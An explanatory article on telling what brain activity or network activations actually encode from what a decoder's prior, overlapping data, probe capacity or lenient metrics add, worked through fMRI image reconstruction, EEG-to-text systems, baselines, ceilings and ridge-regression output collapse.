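# Telling what a network encodes from what the decoder adds

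## How can a decoder succeed without reading the representation?

Brains and artificial neural networks both turn inputs into patterns of internal activity. Researchers call such a pattern a representation when they want to know its content, such as which photograph a person was looking at or whether a word in a network's input is a noun. They have to measure the pattern in a brain, for instance by recording the fMRI signal in thousands of small blocks of tissue (voxels), but they can copy every number in an artificial network directly. An activation is the list of numbers that a network produces at one layer for one input, or for one token (a word or a piece of a word).

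Nobody can read either kind of pattern by eye, so researchers train a second system, a decoder, to turn it into a label, a feature, an image or some text. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa, 2025) traces this practice to experiments around 1991 that used simple linear filters to recover a changing stimulus from the spikes of single neurons. In 2005 Kamitani and Tong trained a classifier that predicted the orientation of a striped pattern from fMRI activity, although each voxel alone showed only a weak preference for any orientation. Those decoders could add little to the output themselves, but many recent ones contain a language model or an image model that can produce a convincing sentence or photograph without any brain data.

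Four tools come up repeatedly. A probe is a small decoder that researchers train on labelled examples to predict one property from a representation. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that these directions can be easier to interpret than single neurons. An image generator turns a list of features into a picture. In brain decoding, an earlier step translates the scan into those features. A verbalizer is a language model that receives the activations of another network, the target model, and describes them in words.

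### Evidence and prior

Bayes' rule gives the probability of some content *s* once a representation *r* is known:

$$p(s \mid r) = \frac{p(r \mid s)\,p(s)}{p(r)}$$

The likelihood, *p(r | s)*, is how probable this activity would be if the content were *s*. The prior, *p(s)*, is how probable *s* was before anyone looked at the activity. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. *Deep adversarial neural decoding* (2017) uses this formula to reconstruct seen images. It finds the image features with the largest product of likelihood and prior, then converts them into an image. Most decoders never evaluate the formula, but they still acquire a prior, because a decoder whose training examples are mostly beaches makes fewer errors if it leans towards beaches.

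Using a prior is legitimate because it improves guesses from noisy data. But when the signal is weak, the prior can determine the guess entirely.

Suppose a person looks at 100 images, 80 of outdoor scenes and 20 of indoor scenes. A crude signal from their brain activity reads either "outdoor" or "indoor", and it is right 60% of the time for each kind of scene.

| | Signal reads "outdoor" | Signal reads "indoor" | Total |
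|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor scene | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Indoor scene | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

Take the 44 images for which the signal reads "indoor". Only 12 of them are indoor scenes. The other 32 are outdoor scenes with a wrong signal, and there are so many of them because there were so many outdoor scenes to begin with. In the terms of Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{indoor} \mid \text{"indoor"}) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.60}{0.20 \times 0.60 + 0.80 \times 0.40} = \frac{0.12}{0.44} \approx 27\%$$

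So "outdoor" is the better guess even when the signal reads "indoor". The most accurate decoder therefore always answers "outdoor" and scores 80% without using the signal, while a decoder that repeats the signal scores 60%. Anyone who picks decoders by accuracy will choose the one that ignores the signal.

A somewhat better signal would not help a decoder that has to name the more likely category. If the signal is right with probability *a*, the best answer depends on it only when 0.20*a* is larger than 0.80(1 − *a*), which means *a* must be above 80%.

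The signal still carries information. The probability of an indoor scene is 20% without the signal, 27% when the signal reads "indoor", and 14% (8 in 56) when it reads "outdoor". A decoder that reported probabilities would show this. A balanced image set would show it too. Always answering "outdoor" scored 80% because 80% of the images were outdoor scenes. With equal numbers of indoor and outdoor scenes, it would score 50%, while repeating the signal would still score 60%.

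### Present, easy to extract, used

A researcher might want to conclude from a good decoding score that the information is present in the representation, that it is easy to extract, or that the brain or network uses it. People easily confuse these three conclusions. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the meanings of "representation" in neuroscience, philosophy and computer science in much the same way.

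Presence is the weakest claim, since it requires only that the activity depends statistically on the content. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) gives the example of a decoder that distinguishes one particular photograph of a cat from one particular photograph of a dog. The decoder should work on activity from the retina, early visual cortex or areas much further along, because the two photographs differ everywhere. Its success proves that the region contains information about the image but reveals almost nothing about how the region codes it.

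How easily information can be extracted depends on its format. The usual test is whether a linear decoder, which takes a weighted sum of the activity and applies a threshold, succeeds. A single downstream neuron could do roughly that, so neuroscientists often call linearly decodable information "explicit". Baker and colleagues point out that the retina's output contains the information needed to identify an object, but in a form that takes a great deal of further processing to extract. They compare this to an encrypted file, which only someone with the key can read. Whether information counts as easy to extract always depends on an assumption about what is extracting it.

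The indoor/outdoor signal falls between these two claims because its information is present, but no decoder can turn it into a reliable answer. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the general proposition that a representation can share information with a variable even when no readout of that representation gets the error below a required level.

The same paper defines use causally. A classifier uses a variable if intervening to change the variable's value changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs. The paper also states that decodability does not imply use. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which experimenters could decode an object's category across much of the visual system, but only some of those areas predicted how people went on to categorise it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a clearer example,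 from a small network trained on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could decode the depth of nesting, the distance between brackets in the nested structure, and which open bracket was due to close next. Removing the directions that the probes had found for depth and distance barely affected performance, while blocking the network's attention to the bracket due to close next severely impaired it. The two interventions differ in kind, so the comparison is not perfectly matched, but probe scores alone would not have shown that their effects would differ.

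A decoder that always answers "outdoor" supports none of the three claims, because it ignores the representation. Whether a score came from the representation is therefore worth checking before arguing over which claim the result establishes.

### Four other sources of a good score

In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn that methods for reconstructing images or text from brain activity can improve without extracting any more information from the brain. These methods can learn more about the kind of stimuli in the experiment, get better at producing images or text in general, or exploit weaknesses in the scoring. Across reconstruction methods and probes, a decoder's success may come from its prior, overlap between training and test data, its own capacity to learn the task, or a lenient metric.

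Nearly all of a decoder's score can come from its prior. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found this in systems that take EEG (electrical activity recorded at the scalp) from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles, and pass it through an encoder to a pretrained language model, which tries to write out the sentence the person read. Jo and colleagues trained and tested the systems on real EEG and on random numbers, in all four combinations. With the language model BART, training and testing on EEG gave a BLEU-1 score of 13.69, which is roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the true sentence. Training and testing on random numbers gave 14.22. For a lukewarm film review, the EEG system produced a sentence about a man's election to the House of Representatives in 1946. One of the three language models, T5, did score higher with EEG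 than with noise, but only by about a point on one mix of the data and half a point on the other.

A decoder can succeed because its training and test data overlap. It has to be tested on new data, because a flexible model can fit its training set perfectly even when the activity contains nothing relevant. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a cat/dog decoder can pass a test on new measurements of the same photographs by learning those particular photographs, even from retinal activity. Testing whether the region separates the two categories requires different cats and dogs. Near-duplicate images cause the same problem but are harder to notice. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) found about 40 clusters of similar images, with considerable overlap between the training and test sets, in a brain-scan dataset that many image-reconstruction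 studies rely on.

A probe is trained on the right answers, so it can learn to do the task itself. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Hewitt and Liang's 2019 question of whether a representation really encodes linguistic structure, "or has the probe just learned the task?" Test data do not settle this, because a probe that has learned the task will also do well on new examples. Similarly, a powerful enough decoder could name objects from retinal activity, but the decoder would be doing the recognising. Hewitt and Liang's remedy, selectivity, compares a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on randomly assigned labels.

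A lenient metric can make a decoder look more capable than it is. Many brain-decoding studies report pairwise identification, which measures how often the decoder's output is closer to the true image than to another image picked at random. Chance is 50%. Suppose the test images fall into 40 equally common categories, and a decoder recovers the category perfectly but nothing else. The random image comes from a different category 39 times out of 40, and the decoder succeeds every time. When both images come from the same category, it succeeds half the time by luck. Its score is 98.75%, which looks like near-perfect image reading even though the decoder cannot tell apart two images from the same category.

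Sometimes the decoder receives part of the answer during evaluation. The original EEG-to-text evaluation used teacher forcing, in which the language model receives the true previous word at each step instead of its own guess. This raised BART's score on EEG from 13.69 to 39.31 and its score on pure noise to 39.69.

### Baseline, ceiling and rescaled score

Researchers can test whether a decoder needs the representation by measuring a no-signal baseline, which is the score the decoder gets when noise or shuffled data replace the representation. They can keep the trained decoder and swap its input at test time, which shows whether its output depends on the input. Or they can retrain the whole system on noise, as Mayo and colleagues do, which shows how well it can score using only the prior and the training targets.

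The test also depends on what replaces the real input. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) repeats the noise test on EEG-to-text systems. Given random noise, an earlier system, GLIM, still produced fluent, empty sentences, while the paper's own system, SEMKEY, collapsed into gibberish. The collapse is a good sign because it means the output depends on the input, but a decoder might also break down because random noise is unlike any recording it was trained on. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, propose feeding the decoder real activity from the wrong trial, which avoids that problem.

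A pipeline's ceiling is the score it would get if it predicted features from the representation perfectly. To measure this for an image pipeline, researchers compute the target image's true features and give them to the generator. If the resulting image still looks wrong, better brain data would not have fixed it.

With both ends known, a score can be placed between them:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

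On the rescaled score, zero means no better than having no signal, and one means as good as the pipeline allows. The raw scores at these two points can be far from 0 and 1. For one image-reconstruction method, Mayo and colleagues report that a standard similarity score ranges from 0.48 with no brain data to 0.88 with perfect features. A raw score of 0.68 would therefore be halfway up the available range, although it could be mistaken for two thirds of the way to perfection.

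The rescaled score also reverses the ranking in the indoor/outdoor example, putting the less accurate decoder first because it is the only one that reads the signal. The decoder that always answers "outdoor" still scores 80% when the signals are shuffled among the images, so its baseline equals its score and its rescaled score is zero. Shuffling lowers the score of the decoder that repeats the signal from 60% to 53.6% (0.56 × 0.80 + 0.44 × 0.20). The ceiling is 100%, because the only step here is from signal to category, so this decoder's rescaled score is 6.4/46.4, or about 14%.

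Zhang and colleagues instead divide the same drop by the decoder's margin over chance. For the decoder that repeats the signal, that gives 6.4/10, or 64%. This is the share of the decoder's success that depended on the signal, whereas the 14% is the share of the possible improvement that the decoder achieved. Zhang and colleagues describe their measure as a diagnostic that still needs validation on independent data.

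If the estimated ceiling is too low, the rescaled score comes out too high, and when the baseline and ceiling are close, small errors in either can change the score a lot. The baseline also has to suit the question. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) uses the same formula for probes, but its baseline is what a few simple parts of the network's input already predict, rather than what noise predicts. Garg trained small networks to pool the results of simulated studies and probed them for an intermediate quantity they needed. When the character of the data changed, the probe's *R²* (the share of variation it predicts) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The best score possible from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the baseline rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The rescaled score therefore went from 0.78 to 0.82. The network was still finding about the same share of what the data offered, so the drop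 in *R²* didn't mean that its representation had got worse.

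## How much of an image reconstructed from a brain scan comes from the brain?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow and oxygen that follow the activity of neurons by a few seconds. The scanner gives one number for each voxel, which in the dataset behind most of the work below is 1.8 mm across and contains a great many neurons. Because blood reflects their activity only indirectly, a scan cannot recover everything the brain holds about an image. Still, *Identifying natural images from human brain activity* (Kay, 2008) showed that scans contain far more information than researchers had believed. Scans are also noisy. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (2025) compares responses to repeated showings of the same image and estimates that random variation between showings is about five times as large as the variation the images cause.

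A prior can make up for some of that noise, and early decoders used one explicitly. In *Bayesian reconstruction of natural images from human brain activity* (2009), Naselaris, Prenger and colleagues combined a model of how early visual areas respond to an image's structure, a model of how areas further forward respond to its meaning, and a prior on what natural images look like and contain. The two models supply the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Because the prior was separate, researchers could examine what it contributed, and Naselaris and colleagues reported that it substantially affected reconstruction quality. In most recent methods, the prior is part of networks that other people trained on enormous collections of images, which makes it much harder to isolate.

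### From voxels to a picture

Shirakawa and colleagues divide a reconstruction pipeline into a translator, latent features and a generator. The latent features are numbers that an existing network computes from an image. The translator predicts those numbers from the voxels, usually by linear regression, and the generator draws an image from its predictions.

Brain-Diffuser, which Ozcelik and VanRullen (2023) present in *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion*, is a good example because the authors trained only the translator. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which people looked at thousands of everyday photographs for three seconds each. For each of four participants, they had 8,859 training images, 982 test images and about 14,000 voxels from visual areas. The pipeline works in four steps:

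1. A regression predicts 91,168 features of an image-compression network called VDVAE. That network turns them into a blurred picture of 64 × 64 pixels, which serves as an initial guess.
2. Two more regressions predict features of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. One set (197,376 numbers) describes the image and the other (59,136) describes its caption.
3. Versatile Diffusion, a generator that learned from captioned web images, takes an enlarged copy of the guess and adds a good deal of random noise to it.
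4. The generator removes the noise in 37 small steps, while the predicted CLIP features steer each step towards the right content.

The regressions produce about 25 numbers for every input voxel, and the generator then produces a detailed 512 × 512 pixel picture. Much of that detail must come from somewhere other than the scan.

All four participants saw the same test images, so comparing their reconstructions gives some idea of which details came from the scans. For a photograph of a plane on a runway, all four show a commercial plane facing right against a blue sky, as in the photograph. For a man with glasses, all four show one person facing left and holding something, but the person's age, sex and clothing differ, and only one wears glasses. The plane and its direction very probably came from the scans. The clothing came from the generator, or from noise in the scans that the generator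 turned into clothing. In another photograph, a teddy bear hides a child's face, but the reconstructions still show human faces.

Takagi and Nishimoto's method has the same overall structure. One regression uses activity in early visual areas to predict the compressed image code of Stable Diffusion, another image generator, and this code gives a coarse picture. In their original version, a second regression predicted the CLIP features of the image's caption, which guided the final image. The results were recognisable but blurred, so Takagi and Nishimoto (2023), in *Improving visual image reconstruction from human brain activity using latent diffusion models*, made the second regression predict the features that BLIP, a captioning network, normally computes from an image. BLIP generates a sentence from these features, and Stable Diffusion generates the final image from the sentence and the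 coarse picture.

With this change, pairwise identification on one standard measure rose from 74% to 86% for the same scans. The new regression may have extracted more information from them. But the gain may also have come from BLIP, which turns a vague reading into the definite, well-formed sentence that Stable Diffusion needs to draw a sharp picture. The score alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

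Takagi and Nishimoto ruled out another possible explanation, that Stable Diffusion had memorised some of the test images. About 7% of the test images were also in its training data. When they removed those images, the original method's score stayed at 74.3%.

### Squeezing the scan through a bottleneck

BrainBits, a method by Mayo and colleagues, measures how much of the scan a pipeline needs. One linear map compresses the voxels into a short list of *L* numbers, and a second map predicts all the latent features from that list alone. The researchers train both maps together, so the list holds whatever helps reconstruction most, and then repeat this for different values of *L*. If a pipeline uses a lot of the scan, its score should keep rising as *L* grows.

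They also measured a no-signal baseline by retraining the maps on Gaussian random numbers, and a ceiling by using the true latent features of each test image. The table gives their approximate results for Brain-Diffuser and the share of its original score that remained when they compressed about 14,000 voxels into 50 numbers.

| Measure | What it compares | Noise baseline | Ceiling | Kept with 50 numbers |
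|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | Overall likeness, modelled on human judgements | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | Content, through CLIP features | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM | Local brightness, contrast and structure | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | Individual pixels | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

The SSIM ceiling is a rough guide at best, because Ozcelik and VanRullen report a score above it, 0.356 for Brain-Diffuser. The two papers may calculate SSIM differently, or perfect features may not give the best possible SSIM. The second explanation is plausible because blur can raise the score. For one participant, the blurred initial guess scored 0.437 and the finished picture scored 0.367.

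Mayo and colleagues conclude that these pipelines use relatively little of the recordings and that the generator's prior accounts for many of the details. The baselines support the claim about the prior, but the percentages are harder to interpret.

Suppose that "95%" means the raw score with 50 numbers divided by the raw score with the whole scan. Then part of it comes free, because noise already earns 0.48. If the whole scan scored 0.70 (an invented figure within the range), noise would earn 69% of that by itself. The scan would have added 0.22. With 50 numbers the score would be 0.665, which is 0.185 above noise, so the bottleneck would have kept 84% of what the scan added. In general, if noise scores *B*, the whole scan scores *F*, and a share *p* of *F* survives, then the share of the scan's contribution that survives is

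$$\frac{pF - B}{F - B}$$

The corrected value is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below 1 and noise scores above zero. A large part of the raw score can be achieved without a scan, which makes the prior look more important. But the bottleneck also destroys more of the scan's contribution than the raw percentage suggests, so 50 numbers are further from being enough.

Fifty numbers can also carry a lot of information, because each is a weighted sum over all the voxels in the visual cortex. The bottleneck therefore does not discard 99.6% of those voxels. Neighbouring voxels often respond alike, and adding their signals cancels some of the noise.

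The same caution applies to the bottleneck's effective dimension, which Mayo and colleagues define as the number of independent directions needed to account for 95% of the variation. It was about 16 for the 50-number bottleneck and 2,257 for the original scans. But noise varies in many directions, so much of the 2,257 may be unrelated to the images. Sixteen directions may also be enough to identify an image. If each reliably took one of two values, 16 directions could distinguish 2¹⁶ = 65,536 images, and ten would be enough to distinguish the 982 test images.

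Mayo and colleagues could decode brightness, contrast and edge strength from even very small bottlenecks, and larger ones improved this only slightly. Decoding of the main object's category, out of 61, kept improving as the bottleneck grew. So a few dozen numbers from the scan may well determine a picture's subject, lighting and rough layout. They cannot determine the position of every leaf on a tree, so the generator has to invent such details.

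The small bottleneck is disappointing for anyone who wants to learn about the brain, because most of the weight in Brain-Diffuser's bottleneck fell on a part of early visual cortex that handles the edge of the visual field. Larger bottlenecks put their weight on the same area instead of adding new ones.

The results for language were weaker. The researchers applied BrainBits to a 2023 decoder by Tang and colleagues, in which a language model proposes possible next words and a second model checks which best fits the fMRI activity. Compressing the scan's roughly 90,000 numbers into 1,000 kept 50% of the performance on BERTScore (a measure of similarity in meaning), 26% on BLEU and 20% on METEOR, which both reward matching words. The effective dimension of that 1,000-number bottleneck was only 5 to 20.

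These percentages make sense only as shares of the improvement over noise, not as ratios of raw scores. Noise alone got a BERTScore of about 0.79. The maximum is 1, so a decoder that kept half its raw score would get at most 0.5, much worse than noise. If Mayo and colleagues calculated the image percentages in the same way, those need no correction, but they do not report whether they did.

The decoder's sentences show more clearly how little it recovered. In one test, the speaker talked about having been to college and envying a woman whose job was washing dogs. Given the whole scan, the decoder wrote about moving to a different state and about a woman with a degree in psychology. With the scan reduced to a single number, it wrote a fluent story about someone running to a bathroom to throw up.

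### Convincing pictures from shuffled scans

A paper's pictures can mislead even when its scores do not. In their original study, Takagi and Nishimoto generated five reconstructions of each test photograph and showed the one that most resembled it. Shirakawa and colleagues tested what this selection could achieve with meaningless input. They arranged the test scans in a table with a row for each image and a column for each voxel, then shuffled every column separately. Each voxel kept its usual range of values, but no row corresponded to a real moment of brain activity.

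First they shuffled only the input to the regression for the coarse picture and kept the real caption features. The best of five images still looked plausible, which is not very surprising, since the caption features still described the content. Then they shuffled the input to both regressions, and the selected images were still convincing.

Choosing the best of several reconstructions by comparing them with the original photograph can produce matches even when the generator uses no brain data. Suppose a generator draws at random from 40 equally common categories, roughly the number of clusters that Shirakawa and colleagues found in the dataset. A single draw matches the photograph's category 2.5% of the time, but at least one of five draws matches it about 12% of the time. Across 982 test images, that would give around 117 pictures in the right category, more than enough to fill a figure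 in a paper.

The shuffling test therefore shows that hand-picked pictures are not reliable evidence. The researchers showed examples but did not compare scores, so real scans may still give better reconstructions than shuffled ones. Takagi and Nishimoto averaged their own scores over all five images, so hand-picking pictures did not inflate those scores. In their 2023 follow-up, they picked the displayed pictures at random, and Ozcelik and VanRullen never selected pictures this way.

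A test with human judges comes closer to measuring what the scan contributes. Zhang and colleagues compile results from NSD-Imagery, a benchmark in which 500 people judged which of two reconstructions matched an image. The wrong option was the same pipeline's reconstruction from different brain activity, so both reconstructions used the same prior, and a pipeline that ignored the scan would score 50%. For images that the people scanned had actually seen, Brain-Diffuser scored 80%, while Takagi and Nishimoto's method scored 49.6%, no better than chance.

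That benchmark has only twelve seen images, six of them simple shapes. On the 982 photographs of the main dataset, Ozcelik and VanRullen list pairwise identification scores of 76% to 83% for Takagi and Nishimoto's method. A decoder that ignored the scan could not score that high. So the method does get some information from the scans, but not reliably enough for people to notice on the benchmark's images.

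### What perfect features would give

Shirakawa and colleagues also ran a recovery check. They gave the generator a test image's true latent features, as when measuring a ceiling, and compared its output with the original image. With both Brain-Diffuser and the method of Takagi and Nishimoto, the output had similar content to the original but looked visibly different.

The check also located the problem within Brain-Diffuser. True VDVAE features alone gave pictures very close to the originals, but the pictures that the diffusion generator made from true CLIP features differed considerably. This result fits well with an experiment by Ozcelik and VanRullen, who removed parts of the pipeline and measured the effect on one participant's reconstructions from real scans. The initial guess alone had a pixel correlation of 0.358 with the photographs and scored 71% in pairwise identification with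 CLIP features. The second stage improved the match in content, raising the identification score to 92.5%, but lowered the pixel correlation to 0.305.

The CLIP features that steer this stage also come from the scan, so the output does not depend on the prior alone. But these features describe what is in a scene much better than exactly how it looks, so the generator produces one of the many appearances that would fit them. Shirakawa and colleagues argue that the results are better regarded as visualisations of decoded meaning than as reconstructions.

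An older method, iCNN, passed the recovery check. It searches for an image whose features in an image-recognition network match the ones predicted from the scan. Kamitani's laboratory both developed iCNN and carried out the check, so the comparison is not entirely neutral. In the human judgements in NSD-Imagery, iCNN did better than Brain-Diffuser on simple shapes (76% against 72%) and much worse on photographs of complex scenes (73% against 88%).

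A prior can also supply correct detail. When Shirakawa and colleagues tried to recover images from the true features of a 19-layer recognition network, adjusting pixels directly worked reasonably well up to about the 11th layer. Adding a prior, in the form of a generator that had learned what natural images look like, extended this to the 15th. The features from those deeper layers still ruled out enough images for the prior to fill in the rest accurately, whereas too many different images fit the CLIP features.

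### A decoder that needs no signal

The image pipelines at least respond to the brain, whereas the EEG-to-text systems that Jo and colleagues tested with noise did not. The BART version did no worse when noise replaced EEG in only training or only testing. Its BLEU-1 score was 13.69 with EEG throughout, 13.87 when trained on EEG and tested on noise, and 14.05 when trained on noise and tested on EEG.

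The output shows that the system had instead learned what kind of sentence to expect. Without teacher forcing, its sentences often began with "He was", whatever the person had been reading. About two thirds of the training examples came from Wikipedia, where that is a likely way for a sentence to begin. Jo and colleagues kept the test sentences separate from the training sentences, so the system was not reciting memorised answers.

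T5 was the one language model that did better with EEG, but how much better depends on the baseline. On one of the two mixes of reading material, it scored 16.76 with EEG and 15.70 when noise replaced the EEG at test time. When Jo and colleagues also trained it on noise, it scored 16.26, which cuts the apparent benefit of EEG by about half. Retraining gives a fairer estimate of what the system could manage without a brain signal, because the model is then tested on the kind of input it was trained on. The remaining half-point advantage is hard to judge because the researchers give no error bars.

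### Do newer papers report a baseline?

Mayo and colleagues complained in 2024 that most earlier reconstruction papers did not report even the no-signal baseline. More recent authors generally accept that there is a problem. *MEIcoder* (2025) reports, partly from its own comparisons, that earlier decoders built on generative models tend to hallucinate and put things in the wrong place. *From "What-If" to "What-Is"* (2026) acknowledges that a generative prior can produce scene details that the decoded signal did not specify.

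Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *NEURONS++* that the usual measures of image quality do not verify that a picture is grounded in brain activity. In addition to using those measures, they alter the fMRI input in small steps, silence some brain regions and amplify others, and examine how the decoded content changes. These tests can show that the output depends on the scan, but they do not measure how well the pipeline would score without one.

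EEG-to-text has progressed more slowly. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) finds that several prominent systems still use teacher forcing during evaluation because their output is otherwise too poor to assess.

Zhang and colleagues checked ten studies of imagined images and other imagined content, published between 2010 and 2026. One reported a no-signal control in full, five did so partially and four not at all. The one that reported it in full decoded categories from EEG, so none of the studies that reconstructed images did. None reported a recovery check, although Zhang and colleagues note that this requires only access to the generator and could still be done for published work.

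The two newest image-reconstruction studies in the review, from 2025 and 2026, counted as partial. They compared each reconstruction with one that the same pipeline made from different brain activity, but that activity did not come from another image of the same category. A pipeline that decoded only the category and left everything else to its generator could still do well on their test.

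## Does a brain decoder recover new images or choose among familiar ones?

New photographs used to test an image decoder may still show kinds of content that were in its training data. A decoder trained on hundreds of giraffe photographs can do well on another one by recognising "giraffe" while the generator fills in the animal's appearance. Zero-shot prediction is harder because the decoder must handle a kind of content absent from its training. A general-purpose decoder needs this ability because nobody can scan a person looking at everything they might ever see.

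### New photographs of familiar things

Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the CLIP features of the captions in the Natural Scenes Dataset and found roughly 40 clusters. One word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis", was enough to describe each cluster, even though the dataset has about 30,000 brain responses per person. When the researchers searched for the training images most similar to a given test image, they often found the same kind of scene with much the same layout.

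They then tried Brain-Diffuser and Takagi and Nishimoto's method on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test photographs come from different categories than its training photographs. Its test set also includes artificial shapes, which are unlike anything in the training set. Both methods still produced realistic pictures, even for simple geometric shapes, but the pictures resembled the originals much less than before. The older iCNN method gave recognisable results on both datasets.

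This comparison changes several things at once, so the failure may have come from the new categories or from the smaller training set. Deeprecon has 1,200 training images, while Brain-Diffuser had 8,859 from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Deeprecon also had no captions, so the researchers paid crowd workers to write them. They used one person's scans from each dataset and illustrated the difference with example pictures rather than scores. Deeprecon and iCNN both came from Kamitani's laboratory.

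Another test used only the Natural Scenes Dataset. The researchers compared the CLIP features that Brain-Diffuser predicted from a scan with the true features of the photograph the person saw and of all 8,859 training photographs. The photograph the person saw was the closest match almost 0% of the time.

A decoder that always recovered the right cluster would also score close to zero. If the clusters were equal in size, each would contain about 221 training photographs, so choosing at random within the right cluster would find the right photograph about 0.45% of the time. The result therefore shows only that the predicted features do not distinguish a photograph from similar ones. The scans contained more detail than those features captured, because features from the middle layers of iCNN's recognition network did moderately well on the same test.

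### Leaving out a whole cluster

A better test of zero-shot prediction removes one kind of image from the training data. To predict the features of a skiing photograph, for example, Shirakawa and colleagues trained the regression without any photographs from the skiing cluster. They also trained a control regression on the same number of photographs, which could include skiing. Then they checked which of the 40 clusters had average features closest to the prediction.

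Guessing would find the right cluster 2.5% of the time. Accuracy dropped substantially for every cluster when it was left out of training, and was often 0%. The smaller training set cannot explain this, because the control regression had the same amount of data. A score of 0% is also worse than guessing, which suggests that the decoder consistently moved unfamiliar images into clusters included in training rather than making random errors.

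Pairwise identification often stayed above its 50% chance level in the same experiment. Suppose a decoder trained without skiing photographs predicts "surfing" for all of them. It never identifies the correct cluster. But a pairwise test only requires its prediction to be closer to the true skiing photograph than to another test photograph picked at random. If the other photograph shows a kitchen or a giraffe, "surfing" will probably be closer to the skiing photograph, and the test will count the prediction as correct.

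The earlier example of 40 categories, with its score of 98.75%, is one case of a formula that Shirakawa and colleagues give. With *k* equally common groups, a decoder that recovers only the group wins with probability *q* when the two images come from different groups, and half the time otherwise:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{k} \times 0.5 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)q$$

With two groups and *q* = 1, the score is 75%. A decoder that identified only whether a scene was indoors or outdoors could reach this score if the two were equally common. With ten groups, the score rises to 95%. Adding groups makes the test easier because the random image is less likely to come from the same group. A high score can therefore result from varied test images as much as from detailed reconstructions.

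### Output dimension collapse

The tendency to fall back on familiar clusters follows partly from the mathematics of the regression. Brain-Diffuser and Takagi and Nishimoto's method both use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Let each row of *X* be a training scan, and let the same row of *Y* be the features of the photograph shown during that scan. With a penalty of strength *λ*, the fitted weights are

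$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

For a new scan *x*, the predicted features are

$$\hat{y} = W^\top x = Y^\top \underbrace{X(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}x}_{m} = \sum_i m_i\, y_i$$

The last expression is a weighted sum of the training photographs' features, *yᵢ*. The new scan determines only the weights, *mᵢ*, some of which can be negative. Whatever the person is looking at, the prediction therefore stays within the span of the training features, which is the set of all such weighted sums. Shirakawa and colleagues call this confinement "output dimension collapse".

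A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are three features, for aeroplane, giraffe and pizza, and three voxels that each respond to one of them. The training set has one aeroplane, with features (1, 0, 0), and one giraffe, with features (0, 1, 0). The scans contain the same numbers. The test image is a pizza, so the correct answer is (0, 0, 1). But every possible prediction has the form

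$$m_1(1,0,0) + m_2(0,1,0) = (m_1, m_2, 0)$$

The third number is always zero. Suppose the pizza produces a full response in the pizza voxel and a half-strength response in the aeroplane voxel, so the scan is (0.5, 0, 1). If the penalty is negligible, the decoder predicts (0.5, 0, 0). The strongest signal in the scan doesn't affect the prediction, because the pizza voxel never responded during training and the regression had no data linking its activity to image features. The generator then receives the features of a faint aeroplane and can draw a sharp one from them. The scan contained information about the pizza, but this decoder could not express it.

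The squared error is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. The missing pizza accounts for 1 of the 1.25, or 80%, and no choice of weights could reduce that part.

*Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* makes the same calculation for real images. It projects an image's true features onto the span of the training features, which requires no brain data and gives the best prediction that ridge regression could make. With Deeprecon's 1,200 training images, this best prediction had 70% as much error as actual predictions from scans when the images were natural photographs, and 40% as much when they were artificial shapes. The best predictions also gave blurred pictures, whereas the true features gave nearly perfect ones.

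The error grew as the researchers cut the training set from 1,200 images to 150, and it remained large when training and test images shared categories. A small dataset can therefore cause collapse even without new categories. This makes it more likely that Deeprecon's size contributed to the poor results of the text-guided methods.

The span is less restrictive in a larger dataset. Brain-Diffuser predicts 59,136 caption features from 8,859 training images, so its predictions can vary in up to 8,859 directions. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the penalty in ridge regression also favours the directions in which the training features vary most. In a clustered dataset, these directions mainly separate the clusters. Predictions can therefore end up near familiar clusters even if the span contains more accurate ones.

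### What would help a decoder generalise?

Shirakawa and colleagues simulated a decoder to find out whether more varied training data would help. They generated artificial features in clusters and converted them into artificial brain activity with a fixed linear map and some noise. Then they trained a ridge regression to recover the features and tested it on a cluster not in the training data. They varied the number of clusters used for training but kept the total at 500,000 samples.

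With few training clusters, the regression never identified the new cluster, but with enough of them it did so as reliably as it identified the familiar ones. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. This is encouraging, because filling the whole feature space with examples would take exponentially more clusters as dimensions were added. The training data only have to cover each direction, because the decoder can combine directions in new ways. In the pizza example, one training image with some pizza in it would have been enough to make the third direction available.

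Real scans are much noisier than the simulated data, real datasets are far smaller, and the brain's response to an image is not a fixed linear map from CLIP features. The simulation shows that ridge regression can generalise under good conditions, but it does not show how many kinds of photograph a real experiment would need.

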